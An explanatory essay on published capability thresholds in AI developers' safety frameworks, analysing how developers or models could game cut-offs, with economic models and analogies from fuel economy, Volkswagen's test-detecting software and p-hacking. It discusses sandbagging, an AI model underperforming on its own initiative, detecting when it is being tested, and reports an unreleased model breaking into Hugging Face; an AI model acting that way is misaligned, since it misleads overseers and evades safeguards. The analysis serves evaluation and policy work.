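# Published capability thresholds as targets for AI developers and AI models

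## What does a published capability threshold say, and what follows from crossing it?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The ability is usually a dangerous one, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing the work of AI researchers. Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies in which they promise to take certain actions if certain things are true of a model.

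Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Developers first published these frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

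The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains the reasoning behind thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer that built every safeguard early would spend money on dangers that may never arise, and one that waited for harm would build them too late. An "if-then" trigger should avoid both mistakes. The Forum pairs the capability threshold with a later test of residual risk, used to decide whether the model is acceptable to release or train further once its safeguards are in place. A developer can skip that test if its model scores low enough on capability.

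Developers run capability evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed a threshold. These range from automated question sets, which are quick but reveal only part of what a model can do, to studies in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out what the model can do. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. So testers use versions without the refusals, supply tools, allow repeated attempts, rewrite prompts after studying failures, or train the model further on the task. OpenAI, in a passage that METR quotes, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

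A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers stopped too soon, or that the developer or the model held the score down on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A developer can do this, for instance, by testing a deliberately weakened set-up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* uses the word only for a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's definition likewise concerns a model whose performance on evaluations differs from its performance under real conditions.

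A developer can use a low score to argue that its model is safe enough because it cannot do the dangerous thing. This is called an inability argument. A company that adopts METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the leading edge, declares its models safe to develop and deploy partly because they fall below a general capability threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, goes further and presumes that its model is below the threshold if it scores worse on public benchmarks than an outside model already judged to be below it. Inability arguments are attractive because the developer does not have to show that its safeguards would hold up against people trying to get round them.

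### What crossing costs

The safeguards are expensive. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers that screen for misuse, access controls for trusted users exempt from the screening, continual attempts to break its own defences, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI has two levels. At "High", it must have safeguards before release and security controls during development. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, and the 2025 version of its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified them.

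In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs on the runs it covers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It was responding partly to the threshold and partly to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another of its unreleased models. Still, the two-week pause gives some idea of the delay a lower score can avoid.

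A published threshold can also leave it unclear what follows from crossing it. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when high cyber risk accompanies long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which the model had not demonstrated. Outsiders had found that clause hard to interpret from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, says that High cyber ability would "probably" require the misalignment safeguards.

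### One decision rule, taken apart

A threshold in a framework is often only a sentence. To base a decision on it, a developer also needs a decision rule: a test set, a level of elicitation effort, a cut-off, a way of combining results, someone who decides, and a consequence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report it published with that model in November 2025, contains a good example because one of its rules includes an exact number.

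The threshold in this case is a "checkpoint" on the way to models that automate AI research. A model reaches it when it can do, unaided, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The test set is 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports from Python projects, each with automatic tests for the fix. Anthropic chose the problems that should take more than an hour, so the test only loosely matches the two-to-eight-hour threshold. For elicitation, the testers gave the model tools, refined their prompts after analysing its failures, and experimented with self-reflection and external memory. The cut-off is a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials.

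Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 problems, or 46.7%. Two more would have put it over the 50% threshold. If the 45 problems are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error on that score is √(0.467 × 0.533 / 45), or about 7.4 percentage points, while the score is only 3.3 points below the threshold. Averaging over ten trials reduces the variation from the model's inconsistency, but not the variation from the choice of problems. A different set of equally hard problems could easily have put the same model above the threshold.

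Anthropic's next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To test for it, Anthropic ran two suites of research tasks and surveyed 18 of its technical staff. The model crossed the line on most tasks in the first suite and scored 0.604 on the second, just above the line of 0.6. Nobody surveyed thought it had reached the threshold, and their median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%, a doubling, which was below the line of a threefold boost. Taking these results together, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

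Most of Anthropic's cut-offs are "rule-out" lines. A score below the line shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a score above it shows only that the test can no longer rule that ability out. "Rule-in" tests have higher bars, and passing one counts as evidence that the model has the ability. Even then, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy, make the decision after weighing all the evidence together. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier rule-outs relied on well-defined automated tests and that this one also drew on the survey and on staff impressions. Its reason is decent, since the test tasks are short compared with a researcher's job, but an outsider could not have worked out the decision from the numbers in the card alone.

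Even on a single test, the result can depend on how the developer combines scores from several attempts. In one task, the model had to write supporting software to improve a weaker model's performance, and the score threshold was 0.9. Its best attempt scored 0.975, but its mean score was below 0.9. Anthropic counted the best attempt, which put the model above the threshold. A developer that counted the mean would have reported a score below the threshold from the same runs.

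Rather little depended on those 21 problems, so the near miss on the coding test gives little reason to suspect a motive. Anthropic aimed by the checkpoint to have met, or nearly met, the security standard for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, and it was already applying ASL-3 safeguards to this model. Crossing the researcher threshold would also have required Anthropic to make a case that it had identified the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

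### Words and numbers

Most published thresholds are not test scores like "above 50% on 45 problems". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its current wording dates from that July. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its framework, both as METR quotes them.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
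|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation |
| OpenAI, High level | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
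| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

Google DeepMind has since issued a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and added Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025; page since updated). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the change, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

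Some of these thresholds come with numbers. Anthropic explains "competitive cost" as within a factor of five, and "dramatic" acceleration as a doubled rate of progress. Neither figure is a cut-off, because no named test measures it. Someone has to judge whether progress has doubled, and how much of that is due to automation.

The developers have reasons for defining thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is young. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. For example, in one biology test for Claude Opus 4.5, biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of questions about creative biological engineering, and the model scored 52% on the test. Anthropic declined to draw a strong conclusion because nobody knows what score on those questions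 would correspond to real help with a weapon.

In 2024, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If a model exceeded that score at the end of a training run, Magic committed to add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or public release. If the evaluations were not ready by then, it would halt development. Exceeding the score therefore required Magic to start testing properly for danger, but did not itself show that the model was dangerous.

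Several other numbers in METR's comparison also only determine when a developer assesses its models. An earlier Anthropic policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (training effort adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed. Naver, a South Korean internet company, brings its quarterly assessment forward if performance has risen sixfold.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does tie release to exact figures. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. But these lines measure conduct. A model that knows a great deal about pathogens and declines to discuss them meets the biology line, and training it to decline is a perfectly honest way to get there. Do the same before a capability evaluation, without removing the refusals for the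 test, and the score stops meaning anything.

### Five things a developer can publish

"Publishing the threshold" can thus mean five separate disclosures. The coding checkpoint for Claude Opus 4.5 is unusual in showing nearly all of them.

| What a developer can publish | In the coding checkpoint | A case where it is missing or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The consequence | ASL-3 security, met or nearly met | OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the safeguards for Critical models unspecified |
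| The threshold in words | Engineering tasks of two to eight hours | Anthropic's policy in 2025 set no threshold for cyber attacks |
| The cut-off | Above 50%, averaged over ten trials | Anthropic set no passing score for the creative biology questions |
| The elicitation protocol | In outline: tools, refined prompts, memory | OpenAI's 2025 framework gives no details of its capability evaluations |
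| The test questions | From a public benchmark | A US government agency runs nuclear tests on Anthropic's models and gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance |

A developer can publish any of these without the rest. For example, it could publish the cut-off but keep the questions secret, or describe its elicitation in full without giving the cut-off. It can also choose when to publish. A cut-off published months before a test gives the developer a target and outsiders a standard to hold it to, but one first published with the result provides neither.

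### Fixing the rule first

Clinical researchers settle such things in advance through pre-registration. Before they see any data, they file a dated document stating what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what would count as a success. Without this safeguard, they could nearly always find some measure or subgroup that gives the answer they hoped for, and they could pick it in good faith. A developer looking at finished scores can similarly decide that the mean matters more than the best attempt, that the threshold was overcautious, or that the test was too easy to mean much.

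In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic calls "pre-registered", PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory plan for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that either of two results would be an important signal: a mean score in the assisted group more than double that of the internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the assisted group. The assisted group's mean score was 0.668, or 1.97 times the internet-only group's, and it averaged 5.8 critical failures. A mean score of about 0.678 would have been double the internet-only group's.

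Without a number fixed in advance, one person could reasonably call 1.97 "about double" and another could call it unremarkable. Because Anthropic had committed to a threshold, it had to report the result as just below it. The commitment was fairly weak, though, because Anthropic attached no particular safeguard to crossing the threshold, described it as highly conservative, and said it might move it later. Participants had four days, compared with two in the trial of an earlier model, so the threshold applied to a somewhat different test each time, although it helps that Anthropic compares each assisted group with its own control group. The card gives no date or registry beside the claim, so outsiders have to trust that Anthropic set the threshold before it had the result.

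Giving an outside auditor a dated copy would fix that last problem, and the auditor could keep it private until the results were in.

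## Why would a known line be worth landing under?

Suppose a developer must pay C for safeguards if its model scores above a cut-off T, and nothing otherwise, but can lower the score at a cost of v per point. Lowering a model's natural score s to T then costs v × (s − T). This is less than C if s is less than C/v points above T, so a developer whose model falls in that range has a reason to lower its score to the cut-off.

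In a simple example, a developer's model would naturally score 55, and any score above 50 requires safeguards that cost 30. The developer can lower the score by making the model less capable, but loses 2 in sales for every point. Lowering it to 50 loses 10 in sales and saves 30 on safeguards. That saving would cover the lost sales from a drop of up to 15 points, so the same reasoning holds for any natural score between 50 and 65. If many developers did this, scores would cluster at 50 and thin out just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and look for it in other regulated fields.

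Both costs vary a great deal in practice. For Claude Opus 4.5, C was small because its ASL-3 safeguards were already in place. OpenAI's pause and extra monitoring around Astra suggest a much larger C. The size of v depends on how the developer lowers the score. It is higher if the developer removes real ability, which makes the product worse, and close to zero if the developer only tests the model half-heartedly, which leaves the product unchanged.

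The difference matters for safety as well as for profit. If the developer gives up the dangerous ability itself, the model scoring 50 is less dangerous than it was at 55, and the threshold has arguably served its purpose. Lowering the score is threshold gaming only if the model remains as dangerous as before.

### Hiding the line

If the developer instead knows only that the line lies somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely, each extra point of score in that range adds a one-in-20 chance of owing safeguards that cost 30, or 1.5 on average. A point of real capability is worth 2, so the developer keeps all its capability and stays at 55. It then has a 75% chance of owing the safeguards, an expected cost of 22.5, but dropping to 40 to be sure of avoiding them would mean giving up capability worth 30.

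The answer changes if the developer can lower the score without reducing capability, at a cost of 0.5 a point. With a hidden line, each point given up saves 1.5, so the developer keeps lowering the score until the risk reaches zero at 40. With a published line, it would stop at 50. The model avoids the safeguards and keeps all its abilities either way, but its reported score is 15 points too low with a hidden line, compared with five with a published one. Hiding the line also removes the telltale cluster of scores at 50. Scores may cluster at 40 instead if developers have the same idea of the range, or spread out if they don't.

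Secrecy therefore helps when lowering the score has a substantial cost for the developer, and can make matters worse when it costs almost nothing. A wide enough range would deter even cheap lowering, but at a cost of 0.5 a point it would have to be more than 60 points wide, and a developer can hardly plan its safeguards around a line that could be anywhere between 20 and 80. The calculations also assume that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A developer that dislikes risk might give up real capability to be sure of avoiding the bill.

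### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. A low score on a weapons test is decent evidence of harmlessness among models that nobody has tuned to score low, but it may not be once low scores earn an exemption from safeguards.

*New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Deliberate threshold gaming is adversarial, since someone with other goals is exploiting the measure. But an honest developer can run into the regressional kind, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains arises whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If a developer trains five equally capable versions of a model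 and releases the lowest-scoring one, it has selected partly for bad luck on the test, and the released version is probably more capable than its score suggests.

Extremal Goodhart is a worse problem because the pressure pushes cases outside the range in which the correlation held. A model trained very hard towards a low score may differ so much from the models used to validate the test that nobody knows what its score means.

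The damage from pressure on a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier paper's assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap. For a capability threshold, G could be a model's real safety and M its measured safety. Pressure means keeping only the cases where M exceeds some value m, then raising m.

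If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, real safety keeps rising as the bar rises. When the bar is high, real safety rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each point added to the bar, where a and b are the variances of G and ξ and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, it rises by 0.8 per point. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the correlation between M and G among the cases that clear the bar approaches zero as the bar rises.

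In their other case, the gap is occasionally enormous, and the biggest gaps tend to occur where real safety is lowest. Expected safety then falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1) as the bar m rises, where a larger k means rarer extremes. For k = 3, doubling the bar cuts expected safety to a quarter. A model that refuses every question in a weapons test has this kind of gap.

Neither result fits a cut-off exactly, because both describe pressure that keeps increasing, whereas a developer facing a published line stops pushing once it is under that line. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave out malicious players, a large omission if the worry is gaming.

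### Drawing the line to allow for gaming

A regulator that expects developers to move below a cut-off can set it lower. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes an acceptance rule. Contestant sees it and may change the features Jury will look at, in return for a deduction from its payoff that both players can calculate. The paper's example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success, which works until parents buy books that nobody reads. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a change that wins acceptance is worthwhile only if the deduction is less than 2. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether v × (s − T) is less than C.

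In the worked example, lowering a model's score costs 2 a point and safeguards cost 30, so no developer will lower a score by more than 15 points to avoid them. If the regulator wants safeguards on every model with a natural score of 50 or more, it can publish a line at 35. Developers whose models have natural scores between 35 and 50 will lower them to 35 and avoid the safeguards. From 50 upwards, reaching the line costs at least as much as the safeguards, so developers will accept the safeguards. The line separates the two groups exactly as the regulator wants, but developers of the harmless models between 35 and 50 have to remove useful ability to avoid the safeguards.

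If a developer loses 0.5 for each point it takes off its model's score, lowering the score by as much as 60 points is still worthwhile. To allow for that much gaming, the published cut-off would have to be −10, so no cut-off on a test scored from 0 to 100 would be low enough.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for getting arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of reaching a state doesn't depend on the starting point. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known fast method always works. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a badly estimated cost function.

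Two of their assumptions matter for AI. First, they score Jury's decisions against Contestant's original state, so every change counts as cosmetic. That fits unread books better than a developer that has removed dangerous knowledge. Second, they assume Jury knows the costs. Developers know C and v much better than a regulator does, and would benefit from understating C and overstating v.

### When developers have to guess

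Hardt and colleagues did not think secrecy was a robust alternative, since rules leak and people can infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when people infer a hidden rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate with a hidden rule minus the error rate with a published one. If the result is positive, the decision-maker makes fewer errors by publishing the rule.

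The price of opacity can be positive because people tend to stop right at the line, or where they think it is. In the earlier example, the regulator set the cut-off low, at 35, to allow for gaming, so a harmless model with a natural score of 45 is supposed to come down to 35. If its developer guesses that the line is at 37, it gives up eight points, at a cost of 16, and still owes the 30. If many developers guess 37, a two-point error can put them all on the wrong side of the line. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity must be positive if the share of people whose outcome changes in this way exceeds twice the best achievable error rate plus twice the decision-maker's learning error. Those people would all have been accepted under a published rule.

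They tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending platform, using real applicants' details and simulated responses. When applicants could learn from only a few past decisions, hiding the rule added about nine percentage points of error. With 4,096 past decisions each, it still added about four points. Applicants with few social connections did worst because they had fewer decisions to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a related finding that unequal access to past decisions leads to unequal outcomes between groups. Among AI developers, newcomers would be the ones lacking information.

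Secrecy looks worse here than it did for the developer who stayed at 55, for two reasons. The applicants treat a single best guess as certain, while that developer knows it is guessing and weighs the whole range of possibilities. The lender also keeps using a rule designed for applicants who know it, though it could adjust the rule if it could predict their guesses. Even here, secrecy sometimes helps the lender, because applicants who should fail can also guess wrong and fail.

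*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a decision-maker who keeps revising the rule. People cannot see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of old ones, as college applicants do when they look up last year's admission scores. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly their memory fades. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a published rule, or ten times as many when γ = 0.9. In other worst cases, the multiplier is the number of different starting profiles that people can make look identical.

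Those are worst cases, not forecasts. Shao and colleagues assume that the decision-maker never randomises and that a perfect rule exists. They also assume that people give up nothing by making any change within their reach, so their result applies to cases where lowering a score is easy. The simple cost model also finds that secrecy can backfire in those cases.

### Telling people what is on the exam

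A regulator might hide what it will test as well as the cut-off. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to study this. For illustration, suppose police watch ten miles of road in every hundred and the fine is 50. A driver who doesn't know which ten miles are watched faces an expected fine of 5 for each mile he speeds. He obeys the limit everywhere if speeding is worth 3 a mile to him, but speeds everywhere if it is worth 8. In the second case, telling him where the police are would at least slow him down on those ten miles.

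Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, an earlier version, says that secrecy works best when police are plentiful or the fine is large compared with the benefit of speeding. By the same logic, pupils who find learning hard learn more when they know exactly what the exam covers, while advanced students should get a vaguer description.

For AI, the counterpart would be announcing which dangers evaluators will examine. If they can examine only a few and precautions are expensive, a developer that doesn't know which ones may do nothing about any of them, whereas one that knows the list will at least deal with what is on it. An important difference is that pupils who know the questions want to score high on them, and the usual complaint is that they learn nothing else. A developer wants a low score, so if it knows the questions, it may be able to fail only those.

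The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer saw more benefit in secrecy. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. If he knows how much each counts towards his pay, he concentrates on the easy one. If the employer keeps the weights uncertain, he protects himself by spreading his effort across both. This works only if the worker dislikes risk, and the employer has to pay him for bearing more of it. A regulator might likewise get developers to attend more evenly to several dangers by not saying how much each will count, provided they respond by taking real precautions and not by lowering every score.

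### Two models of AI regulation

Everyone in these models tries to end up on the favorable side of a threshold. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a published safety minimum can reduce safety even if nobody disguises anything. In their setup, one firm builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

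If all the costs and the revenue rate are 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, then without regulation each firm adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875. If regulation then requires only the adapter to deliver at least 0.49, the builder can stop investing, because the adapter must make up the whole amount or leave the market. The builder's profit rises to 0.245, the adapter's falls to 0.0049, and the product's safety level falls to 0.49. With the same split, a weaker floor of 0.38 lowers safety further, to 0.38, because the builder still gains by investing nothing.

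Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. In their model, the remedy is to regulate both firms. With floors of 0.5 for the builder and 1 for the adapter, safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, because each can now count on the other's contribution. The proofs assume quadratic costs and a regulator that can observe safety exactly. The evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that regulators can't do this, so the model gives a reason to worry about weak floors but no way to tell which floors are too weak.

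Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) start from that difficulty in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, the regulator sees only an AI model's test results, which are subject to chance. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and then earns an amount that depends on the results. The regulator wants entry to be worthwhile for every provider that meets the requirement and no others. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the set of failing results is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that any blend of failing results also fails.

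Checklists tend to break the second condition. Suppose a model must average below 50 on a biology test and below 50 on a cyber test. One of a provider's models scores 60 and 20, and another scores 20 and 60, so both fail. If the provider picks between them at random for each query, the combined service averages 40 on both tests and passes, although every answer comes from a model that failed. A single cut-off on an average score avoids this, since a mixture of two models that both average above 50 must also average above 50.

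The regulator could close the gap by failing every result that a mixture of bad models could produce, but it would then also reject an honest model that scores 40 and 40. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a combined measure, such as a weighted average, though a developer could then offset a high score for one danger with a low score for another.

Providers can also gain from a test's random errors. If the entry fee is 15% of what the market is worth, a provider with a failing model gains on average by applying whenever the test wrongly passes more than 15% of such models. Hiding the cut-off would not remove this incentive, because the provider is relying on luck and needs only a rough idea of its chances.

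### What the models leave out

The cost model doesn't include reputational damage. With cheap lowering and a published line, the developer in the worked example spends 2.5 to save 30, a gain of 27.5. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 275, about nine times the cost of the safeguards, to deter it. Hiding the line reduces the gain to 15, because a developer that stays at 55 might turn out not to need the safeguards. A smaller penalty would then be enough, but only if outsiders were just as likely to catch the developer without a public line to check it against.

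Legal liability would work the same way if someone could enforce it. Singh and colleagues point out that responsibility for harm from an AI model is divided among its designers, data suppliers, integrators and deployers. They also acknowledge that they assume providers are perfectly rational and act alone, while real providers may be cautious or confused, or may collude.

A developer is also made up of people with different interests. Somebody has to run the weak test and somebody has to write it up, and either may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Such staff make lowering a score harder than the technical work alone suggests, and more likely to become public. They are less of an obstacle when the choice looks innocent, such as ending elicitation a week early.

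All these models also assume that people decide how hard to try on the test. An AI model that underperforms on its own initiative pays for no safeguards and loses no sales, so neither C nor v describes what it could gain or lose.

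## What happened where other regulators published exact cut-offs?

The cost model predicts that firms will cluster just on the favourable side of a published cut-off, especially where a small change in the measure saves a lot of money. Fuel economy is a good test of this because carmakers must report a rating for every model and the tax changes abruptly at known values.

### Fuel economy and weight

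Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, created in 1978, a carmaker owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. The tax rises with each further drop of one mile per gallon, up to $7,700 for cars below 12.5. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year burns about 2.4 more gallons a year in the 22.4 car, or 36 more over 15 years. Raising the rating from 22.4 to 22.5 therefore saves the carmaker about $28 in tax for every gallon it saves the driver.

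Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers fine-tuned fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment. They did this at the cut-offs where the tax changed and also on the compulsory fuel-economy labels, which carry no tax but show whole numbers, so a car whose rating barely rounds up looks a full mile per gallon better. According to R&D World, the adjustments included small changes to weight, tyre resistance and aerodynamics.

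Those changes do save fuel, so they are hardly threshold gaming, but the stepped tax misdirects effort. Raising a car from 21.6 to 22.4 miles per gallon saves about eight times as much fuel as raising it from 22.4 to 22.5, yet only the smaller improvement lowers the tax. A tax that rose smoothly would reward both in proportion to the fuel saved. Congress has not changed the steps or rates since 1991.

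Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars. Under the 2015 targets, a car weighing 1,195 kilograms had to travel 18.7 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while one weighing 1,196 kilograms had to travel only 17.2. A carmaker could therefore add one kilogram to the lighter car and lower its target by 8%.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching at these boundaries and concluded that the rules had made cars heavier. In a draft of the paper, they found that 10% of vehicles bunched at the weight steps. The extra weight makes a car more dangerous to other people in a crash, and Ito and Sallee estimated this harm at $1,500 for each altered car and $700 million a year across the market. The evidence of bunching is firmer than these dollar figures, which changed between drafts.

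These carmakers qualified for easier fuel-economy targets by making their cars heavier, without improving fuel economy. Japan's targets for 2030 replace the weight classes with a smooth curve, so there is no longer one particular kilogram worth adding, although a heavier car still gets an easier target. AI developers could respond in the same way to a rule that uses one property of a model to decide how strictly to treat another, such as a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

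### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run their emissions controls fully only during laboratory tests. The US government had published both the limit for nitrogen oxides, 0.07 grams per mile, and the test itself, including the speed a car must hold at each second of a drive on rollers. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested. In ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, and put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

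The regulators' laboratory tests had not exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

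Volkswagen exploited the published test procedure, which made a laboratory drive look unlike any real one. Hiding the emissions limit would have done little to prevent this, because a carmaker that can recognise the test can run its cars as cleanly as possible during it, whatever the limit is.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by keeping the limit public but some of the tests secret. Within days of the scandal breaking, it told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, and a senior official said they did not need to know what those tests were. The European Union added emissions tests on real roads from 2017.

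A company can also exploit a known test procedure without illegal software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia measurements, compared official carbon dioxide figures for European cars with figures from everyday driving. The everyday figures were about 9% higher in 2001 and 42% higher in 2015. The gap grew partly because carmakers learned to exploit leeway in the official test, for instance by preparing test cars more favourably than the ones they sold.

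### Results just under 0.05

Research has a published cut-off set by convention rather than by law. A result counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Journals prefer significant results, and drug regulators generally require them for approval.

A researcher can get a p-value below 0.05 without inventing data. Suppose a treatment does nothing and the researcher measures five unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one of them is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the researcher can then claim that the study was designed to test that outcome. Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking.

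In *Star Wars* (2016), the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 50,000 test results from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.25 and 0.10 and too many just below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Journals' preference for publishing significant results could not explain the whole pattern. They estimated that results shifted below the cut-off made up 10 to 20% of those that narrowly reached significance.

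In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) compared phase II and phase III drug trials, using results that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. Phase II trials give an early indication of whether a drug works, and companies use the larger phase III trials to seek approval. Across both phases combined, the researchers found no spike of results just on the significant side of 0.05, even though drug companies have more money at stake than economists.

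The study found that among phase III trials by small industry sponsors, noticeably more results fell just on the significant side of the significance cut-off than just on the other side. It also found a larger share of significant results in phase III than in phase II, but companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, and this alone can produce a large difference.

Suppose that 20 of 100 drugs work, and that a trial gives a significant result for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. In phase II, 16 working drugs and 4 useless ones get significant results, so 20% of the trials are significant. If the company tests only those 20 drugs in phase III, it can expect about 13 significant results, or 65%, so the rate more than triples without anyone manipulating the data.

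When Adda and colleagues accounted for this kind of selection, it explained almost all of the excess for large companies but only part of it for small ones. They could not tell what caused the rest. A small company may depend on one drug and have less of a reputation to lose, which would fit the cost model, but small companies might also differ from large ones in other ways.

AI developers select among models too, so a series of low scores on dangerous abilities does not by itself prove gaming. The drug results also suggest that the pressure differs between firms, even when they all face the same published cut-off.

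#### Registering the plan

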